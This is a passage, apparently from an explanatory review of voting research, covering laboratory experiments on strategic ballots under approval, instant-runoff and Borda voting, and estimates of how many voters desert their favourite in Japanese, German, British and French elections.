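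Some participants may simply have approved as many candidates as there were places to fill. In a scenario with a strongly disliked candidate, the most common number of approvals matched the number of winners, whether there were one, two or three. But ballots filled in this way can look honest. In another scenario, three candidates were worth 20, 15 and 10 cents and the other two nothing. The share of complete ballots, which approve every candidate of value, rose from 50 percent with one winner to 82 percent with three. With three winners, participants who approved their top three just to match the number of winners would also have cast complete ballots.

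Mistakes cost participants the most when a candidate's victory could lose them money. In the scenario with the disliked candidate, the participant lost a dollar if he won. He had four approvals, as did a candidate worth 25 cents and one worth nothing. The candidates worth 10 and 5 cents had three each.

Suppose two candidates will win and a participant casts the last ballot. If she approves the candidates worth 25, 10 and 5 cents to her, the 25-cent candidate wins and the other four tie for second place. She then earns 25 + (10 + 5 + 0 − 100) ÷ 4, or 3.75 cents on average. If she also approves the candidate worth nothing to her, he takes second place and keeps out the one who would cost her 100 cents, so she earns 25 cents for certain. Approving only the 25-cent candidate and the worthless one works just as well, although that ballot is insincere because it skips two candidates she prefers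 to the worthless one. In this election, 38 percent of participants cast one of the best ballots.

With three winners and no missing ballots, the complete ballot loses 17.5 cents on average. Adding the worthless candidate cuts the loss to 3.3 cents, but only about a fifth of ballots added him, and the complete ballot was the most popular. These errors were substantial by the standards of the experiment, so small stakes cannot fully explain why people missed the optimal ballot.

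### Voting against the clock

If working out a strategic vote takes effort, people in a hurry should do it less. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested this in *Voting under time pressure* (2022) with students at the University of Cologne, 115 of whom were included in the final analysis. The students voted on four options in fixed groups of six. There were three sets of payments, each assigned to two people in every group. Everyone saw the full payment table, but nobody saw any results until the end, so they could not learn from earlier elections.

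Each participant voted ten times by plurality and ten times by approval, with half the participants starting on each method. Four elections under each method were timed. In each timed election, the participant began with 30 extra units, worth 3.60 euros, and lost one unit per second until she voted. After 30 seconds, she could keep thinking as long as she liked without losing more. The computer later drew one of the eight timed elections and paid her the units she had kept in it.

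The clock worked. Average voting time fell from 16.6 to 5.7 seconds under plurality and from 18.3 to 6.0 under approval. The share of sincere ballots changed as follows:

| Method | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 63.5% | 71.5% |
| Approval | 83.7% | 85.4% |

The rise of eight percentage points under plurality is statistically significant, but the change under approval is not. The difference between the two effects is also significant, though only narrowly (p = 0.043).

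One of the elections shows why a plurality voter might desert her favourite:

| Voters | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of type 1 | 63 | 46 | 74 | 78 |
| Two of type 2 | 72 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
| Two of type 3 | 71 | 58 | 83 | 52 |

If everyone votes sincerely, B, C and D tie with two votes each, and a type 1 voter earns 66 units on average. If she switches from D to C, C wins and she earns 74. Participants in this role and the matching one in a similar election voted for C 42 times out of 78 without time pressure and 24 times with it.

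However, a vote for C isn't necessarily strategic. C also gives the group the highest total payoff, so a generous participant might choose him without thinking about ties. Overall, participants cast 292 sincere plurality votes without time pressure and 329 with it. Of the 37 additional votes, 29 came from two roles in which the voter's second choice was also the most profitable for the group, so time pressure may have made participants less generous as well as less strategic.

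Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani partly address this. At the end of the experiment, participants ranked the options knowing that one randomly chosen member would decide for the whole group. A generous person could then rank C first, and their vote for C would count as sincere. Participants ranked their own highest-paying option first 85 percent of the time. Measured against these rankings, sincerity rose from 63.5 to 69.1 percent under plurality, just short of statistical significance, and hardly changed under approval.

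Voting times give some further support. Without time pressure, insincere plurality votes took 21.4 seconds on average and sincere ones 18.7. But slow votes are not always strategic, because people also take longer to choose between options they like almost equally, as Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani explain. A type 1 voter, for example, gives up only four units if C wins instead of D.

### Why the approval result is hard to read

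Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani see the unchanged approval ballots as support for the argument that approval voting gives people no incentive to vote strategically, but a voter can have a strategic reason to choose one sincere ballot over another. In the example above, suppose everyone else approves only a favourite. If a type 1 voter approves only D, three options tie and she earns 66 units on average. If she approves D and C, C wins and she earns 74. She has the same reason to support C as she had under plurality, and she gains the same amount. Both of her approval ballots are sincere, so if she approved C when she had time to think and left him out when she was rushed, the experiment would record no change.

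Participants approved an average of 1.86 options without time pressure and 1.71 with it, a small but highly significant drop. Type 1 voters in particular approved C less often under time pressure. They may have stopped calculating, or they may just have been saving the time needed for another click. In a footnote, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani accept that voters may place the line between approved and unapproved options strategically, but they keep the usual definition, which counts every sincere ballot as non-strategic.

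Random clicking cannot explain why approval ballots were more sincere, because a participant choosing at random would cast a sincere ballot 25 percent of the time under plurality and about 27 percent under approval. The measure can, however, count strategic ballots as sincere. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a proof that, whatever the other ballots are, an approval voter always has a best ballot on which she prefers every approved candidate to every unapproved one, so a perfect strategist could be sincere every time. The 16 percent of approval ballots that were insincere are more likely to reflect mistakes or concern for the group than strategy, and time pressure did not noticeably increase their number.

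Older results on approval voting's resistance to insincere voting depend on assumptions about how people compare ties, such as whether they prefer their second choice for certain or a draw between their first and third. Szczupska (2013), in *Normative Properties of Approval Voting*, tested such assumptions experimentally and found that even the most basic ones held for only a limited share of people. In the Cologne experiment, where participants earned money and a random draw settled ties, a participant who cared only about her average earnings would satisfy these assumptions.

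Scheuerman's participants could gain by calculating how many candidates to approve, but they mostly got it wrong. People sometimes adjust in the right direction, as the majority voters did in Bouton and colleagues' experiment. But those participants voted 100 times and saw the results, whereas the Cologne students never saw any results.

Better evidence for the stability of approval voting comes from an experiment that measured who won. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 144 participants in Spain vote in groups of six, calling the members of half the groups "cooperators" and the rest "competitors". One option in each election paid everyone about the same. Under plurality, this option won less often among "competitors" than among "cooperators", but under approval voting the label made no detectable difference. A lenient definition of sincerity cannot explain this result, but the result concerns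 selfishness more than strategy.

Approval ballots are sometimes less sincere than plurality votes. Bassi's *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (2015) compared plurality, approval and the Borda count in the laboratory. Sincere votes and best responses were both most common under plurality, with approval second. How sincere people appear under each method depends partly on how often the experimenter's payments give them a reason to abandon their favourite.

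## Ranking candidates when the other votes are known

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that voters can sometimes gain from an insincere ranking under instant-runoff voting, as under any acceptable method. Supporters of instant-runoff voting often reply that hardly anyone could work out when one would help, so voters will give up and rank the candidates in their true order. The political scientists David Farrell and Ian McAllister, quoted by Dellis and Kröger, report a consensus that complex methods make it "all but impossible for voters to act in a strategic manner".

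A voter who cannot work out which ballot would serve her best might rank the candidates sincerely, but she might also vote as she would under plurality, copy other people or guess. Dellis and Kröger tested which of these happens.

### Hard for a computer

The idea that computational difficulty might protect an election from strategic voting comes from computer science. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked how long a computer would need to find a useful insincere ballot, given every other ballot. For many voting methods, including the Borda count, a computer can do this quickly. A voter who wants to elect X ranks X first, then fills each remaining place in turn with any candidate who can take it without overtaking X. If no remaining candidate can take the next place, none of her possible ballots can elect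 X.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick also found a voting method for which no such shortcut is likely to exist. Two years later, in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, Bartholdi and Orlin (1991) proved that instant-runoff voting has the same property, because deciding whether one voter can elect a given candidate is "NP-hard". Computer scientists generally assume that any program for solving an NP-hard problem will, in the worst cases, take time that grows extremely fast with the size of the problem.

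For a single voter, the difficulty of finding a useful insincere ballot depends on the number of candidates. With three candidates she has only six possible rankings, and with four she has 24, so a computer can try each one and count the votes. In New York City's 2021 Democratic primary, voters could rank up to five of thirteen candidates. There are 154,440 ways to fill all five places, far too many for a person to check but not for a computer. A worst-case result also doesn't show how often the worst cases occur. In researchers' test elections, programs could nearly always easily find a useful insincere ballot or show that none existed.

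The mathematical result therefore gives little protection in elections with few candidates. A problem that is trivial for a computer can still defeat most people, though, and instant-runoff voting has a feature that makes it especially confusing. Ranking a candidate higher can make him lose, a property that researchers call non-monotonicity. Suppose 21 people vote like this:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
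|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | A | B |

A has eight first places, B seven and C six. C goes out, his six ballots pass to A, and A beats B by 14 to 7. If the two people in the second row decide they like A best and move him above B, A has ten first places, C six and B five. B then goes out, his five ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 11 to 10. A loses because the two extra first places he took from B left him facing C instead of B in the final count.

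The method for Borda works because moving a candidate up a Borda ballot never hurts him. Under instant-runoff voting, a voter who wants to help a candidate also has to consider moving him down. In the second version of the election above, two of A's ten supporters could make him win by ranking B first.

### Three ballots on a screen

For a 2024 paper, Dellis and Kröger recruited 104 people in Quebec City and Montreal. Each participant voted in a group with three computerised voters and saw those voters' completed ballots before ranking all the candidates. Candidate A was worth 40 dollars to the participant, B 30, C 20 and, where there was a fourth candidate, D 10. The candidates appeared on screen as colours in random order. Dellis has since listed a retitled version of the paper among his working papers.

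The researchers chose six sets of computerised ballots, three with three candidates and three with four. Each participant faced every set twice in a row under each method, instant-runoff voting and Borda, for 24 ballots in total. About half started with each method, and at the end the computer drew one election for payment. Because both methods use the same kind of ballot, any difference between them comes from how they count it, not from the effort of ranking several candidates.

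In one situation the computerised ballots were BAC, BAC and CAB. On average, the participant's six possible rankings would earn her:

| Her ballot | Instant-runoff | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | $32.50 | $35.00 |
| ACB | $30.00 | $40.00 |
| BAC | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| BCA | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| CAB | $25.00 | $30.00 |
| CBA | $25.00 | $30.00 |

Under instant-runoff voting, a candidate needs three of the four first places to win. If the participant votes sincerely, B has two and A and C have one each, so a random draw eliminates A or C. If A is eliminated, the participant's ballot passes to B, who wins. If C is eliminated, the ballot that ranked C first passes to A, which leaves A and B tied with two each, and another draw picks the winner. A therefore wins a quarter of the time and B the rest, which is a better result for the participant than any other ranking gives.

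Under Borda, the three computerised ballots give B four points, A three and C two. The sincere ballot adds two points to A and one to B, so they tie at five. If the participant instead buries B in last place, B stays on four points and A wins outright with five.

On their first attempts in this situation, 48 percent of participants cast the best Borda ballot, although it meant ranking their second choice last. Only 25 percent cast the best instant-runoff ballot, even though it was their honest ranking. Another 57 percent ranked B first, A second and C third.

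### Fewer optimal ballots, but hardly more sincere ones

The table below shows the results of first attempts across all six situations. The last two columns give the percentages that random rankings would produce. The rows overlap because a sincere ballot, for example, may also be optimal.

| Percentage of ballots | Instant-runoff | Borda | Instant-runoff, random | Borda, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
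| Optimal | 35.4 | 49.2 | 18.8 | 11.8 |
| Sincere | 20.0 | 18.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Top two swapped | 38.5 | 28.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Copied from the other voters | 23.4 | 22.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

Participants found the optimal ballot significantly less often under instant-runoff voting, even though several of the situations had more optimal ballots under that method. Many who did find it seem to have done so by accident. Dellis and Kröger checked how often people cast the same ballots in situations where those ballots were not optimal. Under instant-runoff voting, people cast them 34.4 percent of the time when they were not optimal, almost as often as when they were (35.4 percent). Under Borda, the rates were 20.4 and 49.2 percent.

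This supports the claim that instant-runoff voting discourages strategy. It gives much less support to the claim that people vote sincerely instead, because the share of sincere ballots was about the same under both methods. More than half of the instant-runoff ballots were neither optimal nor sincere.

The failure is easiest to see where the computerised ballots were BAC, CAB and CAB. The sincere ranking was the only optimal ballot there under both methods, so participants could find it either by calculating or by simply ranking the candidates in their true order of preference. Under Borda, 55 percent cast it, compared with 22 percent under instant-runoff voting. In the other five situations, where the sincere ranking was not optimal under Borda, sincere ballots were at least as common under instant-runoff voting as under Borda. The difference was statistically significant or nearly so in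 three of those five.

Switching from Borda to instant-runoff voting lowered the chance that a voter cast an optimal ballot by 11 percentage points, and adding a fourth candidate lowered it by 18. These estimates come from the researchers' statistical model, which controls for the number of optimal ballots. With four candidates, the two methods no longer differed significantly.

Dellis and Kröger also tried to measure the difficulty by timing successful participants. The two people who found an optimal ballot on every first attempt took an average of 170 seconds under instant-runoff voting and 81 under Borda. But among the 17 who succeeded at least nine times out of twelve, the averages were 75 seconds under instant-runoff and 80 under Borda. So the evidence that voting well takes longer under instant-runoff comes from a few very careful people.

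### Why people swapped their first two choices

The swap, which Dellis and Kröger call "Lifting", resembles a compromise under plurality. Participants may already have had the habit, since Quebec elects its politicians by plurality. The experiment also encouraged it, because in all six situations none of the computerised voters ranked the participant's favourite, A, first. A participant who looked only at first places would have given up on A every time.

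People seemed to pay attention to how many computerised voters had put a candidate first. In the three-candidate elections under instant-runoff voting, 68 percent of people put B first when two computerised voters had done so, compared with 43 and 49 percent when only one had. With four candidates, 58 and 63 percent put B first when one computerised voter had, compared with 29 percent when none had.

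The number of first places B had on the other ballots was a poor guide to whether ranking B first would help. In the situation where B had none, the computerised ballots were DBCA, CBAD and CABD. If the participant ranked sincerely, B was eliminated immediately and C was certain to win. If she voted BACD, B survived the first count and could pick up the D voter's ballot later, so B had a one in four chance of winning. Participants put B first least often in this situation, where it could help them, and most often when the other ballots were BAC, BAC and CAB, where it could only hurt them.

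Six situations are too few to be conclusive, and when B had two first-place votes, participants who ranked him first could also have been copying the other voters. But Bouton and colleagues saw a similar habit under two-round voting, where participants coordinated even when sincere voting was an equilibrium. People who had already voted in twelve Borda elections copied less often under instant-runoff voting, but they did not swap significantly less.

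Risk aversion cannot explain why participants swapped A and B in the three situations where sincere ranking was optimal under instant-runoff voting. In those situations, the swap moved all of A's chance of winning to B and left the chances of C and D unchanged. A risk-averse participant therefore gained no protection from a bad result and traded some chance of 40 dollars for the same chance of 30.

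In these three situations, however, the swap cost participants an average of only $2.50 to $3.13 compared with the optimal ballot under instant-runoff voting, against $10 under Borda. They therefore had much less reason to avoid it under instant-runoff voting, regardless of how hard the method was to understand. Dellis and Kröger estimate that an extra dollar of expected earnings raised the chance of an optimal ballot by 3.4 percentage points. Even after allowing for this effect, they estimate that instant-runoff voting increased the share of non-optimal swaps by about six percentage points.

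Copying is harder to understand, because a copied ballot was never optimal. The researchers counted a ballot as copied if its ranking disagreed with the three computerised ballots on the fewest pairs of candidates in total. When those ballots were BAC, CAB and CAB, 22 percent of participants voted CAB under each method, ranking first the candidate worth least to them. This resembles the plurality experiments in which people voted for their last choice because he led the poll.

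Copying was about equally common under both methods, so it was probably not a reaction to complexity. Participants who gave away more money in a hypothetical choice copied more often, perhaps because they wanted to please the rest of the group. Dellis and Kröger write that participants knew the other voters were not people in the session. But the instructions described them as three "persons" who were not present, so some participants may have thought they were respecting somebody's wishes.

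### Experience and earnings

When participants faced the same situation a second time, they changed their ranking 47 percent of the time under instant-runoff voting and 26 percent under Borda. The changes raised their average earnings by 11 cents under instant-runoff voting and by 67 cents under Borda. The share of optimal ballots rose by 3.4 percentage points under instant-runoff voting and 4.3 under Borda, but only the increase under Borda was statistically significant. Among participants who had cast an optimal ballot the first time, 92 percent cast one again under Borda, compared with 61 percent under instant-runoff voting.

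Dellis and Kröger conclude that instant-runoff voting is hard to learn because it is complex. The random draws used to break ties must have made it harder too. In all six situations, even the best instant-runoff ballot left the winner to chance, whereas the best Borda ballot decided the election in five of them. When the other votes were BAC, CAB and CAB, a participant who cast the best instant-runoff ballot still got her last choice half the time, which gave her good reason to try a different ballot next time. Ties are common with four voters but rare with thousands, so this obstacle may matter little in real elections.

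Taking more time improved people's chances of casting an optimal ballot under Borda, but under instant-runoff voting it did not reduce sincere, swapped or copied ballots that were not optimal. Participants with a graduate degree did better under instant-runoff voting. Dellis and Kröger write in their introduction that numerate participants tended to do better under Borda and no better under instant-runoff voting, but none of the numeracy coefficients in their main model is statistically significant under either method. Some sincere ballots may have had a moral motive, because in the same model people who found lying acceptable were less likely to cast a sincere instant-runoff ballot when it was not optimal.

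On first attempts, participants earned an average of $23.21 under instant-runoff voting and $28.33 under Borda. To find out how much of the $5.12 difference came from people's choices, the researchers recounted the instant-runoff ballots under Borda. Those ballots would have earned $25.65, which is $2.68 less than the ballots people cast under Borda. The researchers therefore attribute 52 percent of the difference to behaviour and the rest to the counting method.

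Counting both sets of ballots by instant runoff gives a very different answer. The instant-runoff ballots earned $23.21 and the Borda ballots would have earned $23.34, so behaviour accounts for only 13 cents. Dellis and Kröger prefer the Borda comparison because Borda uses every place on the ballot, while instant-runoff voting may never reach the lower ones. But a mistake in a place the count never reaches does a voter no harm, so the 52 percent overstates what people lost under instant-runoff voting. It is still remarkable that people would have done no worse under instant-runoff voting with ballots they had designed for Borda. On second attempts, the Borda ballots would have earned significantly more, by 34 cents.

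Participants also had less to win under instant-runoff voting. The best possible ballots would have earned an average of $25.94 under that method and $34.17 under Borda, while random rankings would have averaged $21.31 and $22.44. Participants achieved about 41 percent of the possible improvement over random voting under instant-runoff voting and 50 percent under Borda, so they did worse under the former, but by less than the dollar amounts suggest. How well a person voted therefore affected earnings less under instant-runoff voting, which helps to explain why earnings were more equal under that method. Dellis and Kröger count this equality in its favour.

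### Why one experiment found 91 percent and the other 20

Van der Straeten and colleagues found 91 percent sincerity under instant-runoff voting, and Dellis and Kröger found 20 percent. Much of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of candidate pairs and the second is a share of whole ballots. The earlier experiment had about 0.9 insincere pairs per ballot, and Dellis and Kröger point out that their swapping rule would produce roughly one per ballot.

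Counting by pairs makes their own participants look much more honest. Over both attempts, 67 percent of the pairs on their instant-runoff ballots were in the sincere order. That is still far below 91 percent, and random rankings would score 50 percent.

The earlier participants were more sincere, at least at first. In their first instant-runoff election, only about 4 percent of pairs were insincere, or about 35 pairs on 84 ballots. Even if each of those pairs was on a different ballot, more than half of the ballots must have been entirely sincere.

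Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the candidates. With five of them spread along a line, many pairs are easy to rank, and a voter on the far left is unlikely to put the far-right candidate above her favourite by mistake. The participants' influence also differed. In the earlier experiment, one person in a group of 21 could rarely change the result and knew little about how the others had ranked the candidates. Dellis and Kröger chose situations in which the participant's ballot affected who won. With only four voters, such situations make up 81 percent of all possible combinations of the other ballots when there are three candidates and 89 percent when there are four.

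Seeing the other ballots should make it easier to find the best ranking, so if most people fail even then, they are unlikely to manage it in a real election with only polls to go on. The low level of sincerity is less likely to carry over to real elections, because participants could copy the ballots they saw and were reminded each time that nobody else put their favourite first. Voters who know less about how others will vote may be less tempted to depart from their true order.

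Participants also had to rank every candidate, as Australians do when they elect their House of Representatives. Any careless reversal, even among candidates a participant didn't care about, made her whole ballot insincere. Many other places let voters leave such candidates unranked. In an earlier experiment, Dellis and two other colleagues found that allowing this can change both how people vote and who wins.

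## How many voters desert their favourite in national elections

Estimates of strategic voting in national elections range from about 3 to 85 percent of voters, partly because elections and surveys differ. *On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2013) cites work showing that a change in survey design can alter the estimate by a factor of seven. But the widest gap arises because some researchers count insincere votes, while others count the voters who would cast one if they had reason to.

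Suppose 480 of 1,000 voters like A best, 420 like B best and 100 like C best. Three quarters of each group are strategic, and the rest always vote for their favourite. Everyone expects a race between A and B, and all of C's supporters care which of the two wins, so C's 75 strategic supporters desert C. The other 675 strategic voters already prefer A or B, so their best vote is also their sincere one. Thus 75 percent of voters are strategic, but only 7.5 percent of votes are insincere. If only 40 of the 1,000 voters liked C best, insincere votes would fall to 3 percent, even with the same share of strategic voters.

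### Strategic voters and insincere votes in Japan

Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated that 63 to 85 percent of voters in a Japanese general election were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 percent voted for someone other than their favourite. Earlier studies had mostly put "strategic voting" at 3 to 17 percent, but Kawai and Watanabe argue that these studies measured votes for someone other than the voter's favourite. Their own estimates are ranges because the data do not determine a single number. In their 2010 working paper of the same title, the ranges were 75 to 80 percent and 2.4 to 5.5 percent.

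In the September 2005 election, plurality voting filled 300 of the 480 seats in the House of Representatives. Kawai and Watanabe used 175 of the 300 plurality districts, nearly all with three candidates. They worked from the vote totals and population statistics of each municipality, with about nine municipalities per district, and had no surveys or individual ballots.

They first compared municipalities within a district, where people face the same candidates and presumably expect the same close races, to see roughly how age, income and education relate to political preferences. They then compared similar municipalities in different districts. For example, two liberal towns, one in a liberal district and one in a conservative district, might each choose among a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. If everyone votes sincerely, the towns should vote alike. If many people vote strategically,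 the town in the conservative district should lean towards the centrist, because the liberal has little chance there. The larger such differences are, the more strategic voters there must be in the model to explain them.

The inference fails if similar towns vote differently for reasons other than strategy. The model allows for a candidate's experience and home town and for random local variation. But a candidate's unusual popularity across a whole district, or the influence of conservative neighbours on a liberal town, would still look like strategy. The model also assumes that nobody votes for their last choice, though a fair number of people did in the online experiments when that candidate led the poll.

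A "strategic voter" in this model may still vote for her favourite. She considers which ties are likely, but Kawai and Watanabe assume only that she thinks a tie involving a stronger candidate is at least as likely as one involving a weaker candidate. If she thinks all the ties are about equally likely, her best vote is for her favourite, even if he is in third place.

Japan Communist Party candidates, who were usually far behind, averaged 7.7 percent of the vote where they stood. According to the 2010 paper, they would have averaged 8.4 to 10.2 percent if everyone had voted sincerely. By that estimate, they lost between a twelfth and a quarter of their supporters, although about three quarters of voters were supposedly strategic. The three-quarters figure is therefore not the share of people who will abandon a hopeless candidate.

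Even a few insincere votes can change who wins. In the 2010 paper, Kawai and Watanabe estimate that with sincere voting the governing Liberal Democratic Party would have lost 20 to 45 of its 131 seats in these districts. They attribute the large effect to the many narrow margins. However, their simulation lowers the party's average vote share by 4 to 7 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a total of only 2.4 to 5.5 percent insincere votes. The seat estimates deserve less confidence than the finding that insincere votes were few.

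### Voters whose favourite cannot win

Germany's ballot shows voters' preferences more directly, because each voter casts two votes. The list vote goes to a party and largely determines how many seats it gets in parliament, while the candidate vote helps elect a local representative by plurality. Supporters of a small party can usually give it their list votes without wasting them, but the party's local candidate often has no chance of winning.

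Spenkuch compared the two votes in the federal elections of 2005 and 2009, using results from individual precincts. Suppose a small party gets 10 percent of the list vote in one precinct and 20 percent in another in the same district. If all its supporters are loyal, its candidate should also do 10 points better in the second precinct. If he does only 6.5 points better, about 35 percent of the additional supporters have deserted him. Both precincts have the same candidates, so a candidate's general popularity doesn't affect the comparison.

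About 35 percent of voters deserted their favourite candidate when that candidate was out of the race, and this figure hardly changed under more than 25 ways of deciding who was out. Spenkuch estimates that about one district in ten would have had a different winner if nobody had voted strategically. Many of these changes offset one another, so the effect on the parties' national totals was modest.

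The method assumes that the list vote is sincere, but sometimes it isn't. Germans also use what *Ticket-splitting and strategic voting under mixed electoral rules* (Gschwend 2007) calls a coalition insurance strategy. A supporter of a large party gives her list vote to a small ally to help it reach the 5 percent it needs for seats. If she votes for the large party's candidate, she looks like a supporter of the small party who has deserted its candidate, even though she has voted for the candidate she likes best. If many voters do this, the 35 percent is too high.

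Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, used surveys from the British elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015 to identify voters who had a reason to desert their favourite. The 24,923 respondents had rated the parties from 0 to 10, and Eggers and Vivyan treated each rating as the value to the respondent of that party's candidate winning. They estimated the chance of each tie from the actual constituency result, allowing for about as much uncertainty as expert forecasters faced. They then calculated each respondent's *tactical incentive*, the expected benefit of the best insincere vote minus that of the sincere vote. In the first section's plurality example, where the totals for B and A were 56 and 14 ten-thousandths, the tactical incentive would be 42 ten-thousandths.

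The measure includes how strongly people prefer each party, so it can distinguish between two voters whose favourite came third. In Colne Valley in 2010, the Conservative won and Labour finished third, just behind the Liberal Democrat. Labour supporters had a reason to switch to the Liberal Democrats if they liked that party almost as much as Labour, but not if they disliked it almost as much as the Conservatives.

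About a third of the respondents had an incentive to vote insincerely. Of these 8,066 people, 38.7 percent cast the most useful insincere vote, compared with 3.5 percent of the 16,857 who had no such incentive. Eggers and Vivyan call this difference of about 35 percentage points *strategic responsiveness*. Among the tenth of respondents with the most to gain, about half deserted their favourite.

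In the same data, the share of people who vote strategically depends on how strategic voting is defined. Insincere votes of this kind made up 15 percent of the total. Whatever their reasoning, 78 percent of respondents cast the ballot that was best for them, but 68 percent would have done so if everyone had voted for their favourite, because most people's favourite was already a reasonable choice.

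The party ratings are the weak point in this design. A voter may like the Greens best but want a Labour representative, because another Labour seat makes a Conservative government less likely. Her Labour vote is then sincere, but it looks like a desertion when compared with her ratings. If voters adjusted their ratings to fit a vote they had already cast, that would hide some desertions. Eggers and Vivyan got similar results when they used ratings of party leaders instead, though leader ratings would not entirely remove either problem.

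Nor should one expect the British figures wherever plurality voting is in use. India elects its parliament that way too, yet Heath and Ziegfeld (2022) titled their article on the country *Why So Little Strategic Voting in India?*

### When small parties need 5 percent

Under proportional representation, voters can still waste their votes if a party needs a minimum share to win any seats. In France's 2024 election to the European Parliament, 31 of the 38 lists fell short of the required 5 percent, and together they took 12 percent of the vote. Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds*, asked people how they would fill in a ballot on which a vote for a failed list passed to their next choice. They compared the list each person ranked first with the one that person had voted for or intended to vote for.

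One sample was made up of volunteers who answered before the election, and the other of people a survey company paid to answer after it. Everyone filled in two hypothetical ballots, the first with up to two choices and the second with as many as they liked. The researchers weighted the percentages in the table to match the parties' actual support.

| First choice on the hypothetical ballot | Volunteers, two choices | Volunteers, any number | Paid sample, two choices | Paid sample, any number |
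|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same list as their real vote | 73.5 | 70.2 | 84.3 | 80.4 |
| A less popular list | 22.6 | 28.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| A more popular list | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Did not rank the list they voted for | 3.6 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 10.4 |

Delemazure and colleagues treat the second row as the typical strategic vote, in which someone abandons a small list for a larger one. This gives a range of 5 to 29 percent, but the two ends come from very different groups of people. The volunteers were recruited mostly through social media and mailing lists, and 92 percent had been to university, so weighting by party cannot make them representative of France.

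The paid sample resembles the electorate more closely, but its answers were noisier, and some participants seem to have rushed through the form. Between 9 and 10 percent failed to rank the list they said they had voted for, a larger share than was classified as strategic. Some apparent desertions are presumably careless answers too.

The comparison also assumes that the first choice on the hypothetical ballot is the voter's true favourite. That ballot had no effect on the election, so people had little reason to be strategic. But they had just read about wasted votes and had access to the posters and manifestos of all 38 lists. Some may have chosen a small list that they had not known about when they decided how to vote, and the comparison would wrongly count them as having deserted it.

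### Loyalty or miscalculation

Most of the British respondents who would have gained by deserting their favourite did not do so. A voter may stay because she misjudges the race, or because she wants to declare her support whatever the result. The second motive is called expressive voting. Eggers and Vivyan describe both with a simple condition, in which a person casts the insincere vote only if

tactical incentive > b + ε,

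where b is the value she places on voting for her favourite and ε is the amount by which she underestimates the incentive. A large b and a large ε lead to the same vote, so to tell them apart, researchers need a situation in which the facts are hard to miss, or else separate information about what voters want and know.

France holds the second round of its parliamentary and local elections soon after the first, and by then voters can look up how each candidate did. The top two candidates from the first round always qualify, and a third does so if more than 12.5 percent of registered citizens voted for him. In *Expressive Voting and Its Cost*, Pons and Tricaud (2018) compared races in which the third candidate narrowly qualified with races in which he narrowly missed. Their sample had 7,257 races, 3,799 of them in parliamentary elections between 1978 and 2012 and the rest in the local elections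 of 2011 and 2015.

Races just above and just below the line should otherwise be alike, so a difference in their results can be attributed to the third candidate. Some candidates who qualify withdraw, so crossing the line only makes a three-way race more likely, and the researchers have to correct for this. The estimate applies to races near the line in which a candidate who qualifies stays in. It would be wrong if qualifying affected the result in some other way, for example if a candidate withdrew in return for a deal and then campaigned for one of the others.

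When a third candidate ran, more people voted for a candidate and the two leaders received fewer votes. So some of the third candidate's supporters would otherwise have stayed at home or cast a blank ballot. Others would have voted for one of the leaders, and they gave up their influence over which leader won to stay with the third candidate. This mostly hurt the leader closer to the third candidate in ideology, and caused that leader's defeat in a fifth of the races.

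Pons, Tricaud and McIntyre (2019), in *Expressive voting and its costs*, conclude that many of these supporters were voting expressively. They also blame the candidates who stayed in, and recommend that similar parties agree in advance on who should withdraw. Ignorance is a poor explanation because the first-round results were published, but some supporters may have wrongly hoped that their candidate could still win. If 60 percent of registered citizens vote, a threshold of 12.5 percent of the register is about 21 percent of the votes, so a third candidate near the threshold may not be far behind the second.

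Eggers and Vivyan took the other approach and used British voters' survey answers. In 2015, respondents said whether they thought people who vote for small parties are throwing away their vote, and whether people should vote for the party they like most even if it is unlikely to win. Those whose answers favoured affecting the result responded substantially more to the tactical incentive, as did those who correctly predicted the local winner. Both b and ε therefore seem to matter, although voters with different attitudes and knowledge may also differ in other ways.

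In the French survey, 47 percent of the paid sample said they would be likely to vote for a small list closer to their interests even if their vote might not count, and 37 percent said they would not. Respondents had just read an explanation of how such votes are lost, so ignorance of the threshold is unlikely to explain the 47 percent. But a survey answer has no consequences, and many more people said they would vote this way than voted for lists that fell below the threshold.

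German voters who desert a hopeless candidate seem to respond to the possible results. Spenkuch found that they tended to move to the candidate of a likely coalition partner, and that they deserted more often when they had an acceptable alternative and when the election seemed critical. None of this should have mattered if voters cared only about declaring support. Yet nearly two thirds stayed with candidates who could not win, which purely strategic voting cannot explain. In a later article, *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (2018), Spenkuch tested both theories on German elections and concluded that neither accounts for the main patterns. He also found that voters do not divide neatly into sincere and strategic types.

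This fits the British evidence that desertion rises steadily with the incentive to desert. A voter who enjoys supporting her favourite may do so when little is at stake but desert it in a close race between another party she likes and one she detests. The share of "strategic voters" would then depend partly on the election.

Some voters can make quite unusual calculations when the situation is clear. In 2005, a candidate's death delayed the vote in one German district until the results everywhere else were known. Because of a flaw in the electoral system, one party could gain a seat by receiving fewer votes. Spenkuch's *Please don't vote for me* used this by-election to measure strategic voting and put a lower bound of 9 percent on it. Few elections give voters such exact information or publicise a paradox so widely, so this is better evidence of what some voters can do than of what they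 usually do.

A vote for a trailing candidate may also be a rational attempt to influence the result by someone unsure which candidate is stronger. *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt, 2007) models a majority that must unite behind one of two challengers, when each voter has only her own imperfect information about which is stronger. Even if all the voters are fully rational, only some desert their favourite, so the majority does not unite completely. This explanation suits a first round or a plurality election with poor polls better than a French second round.

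### Who loses influence

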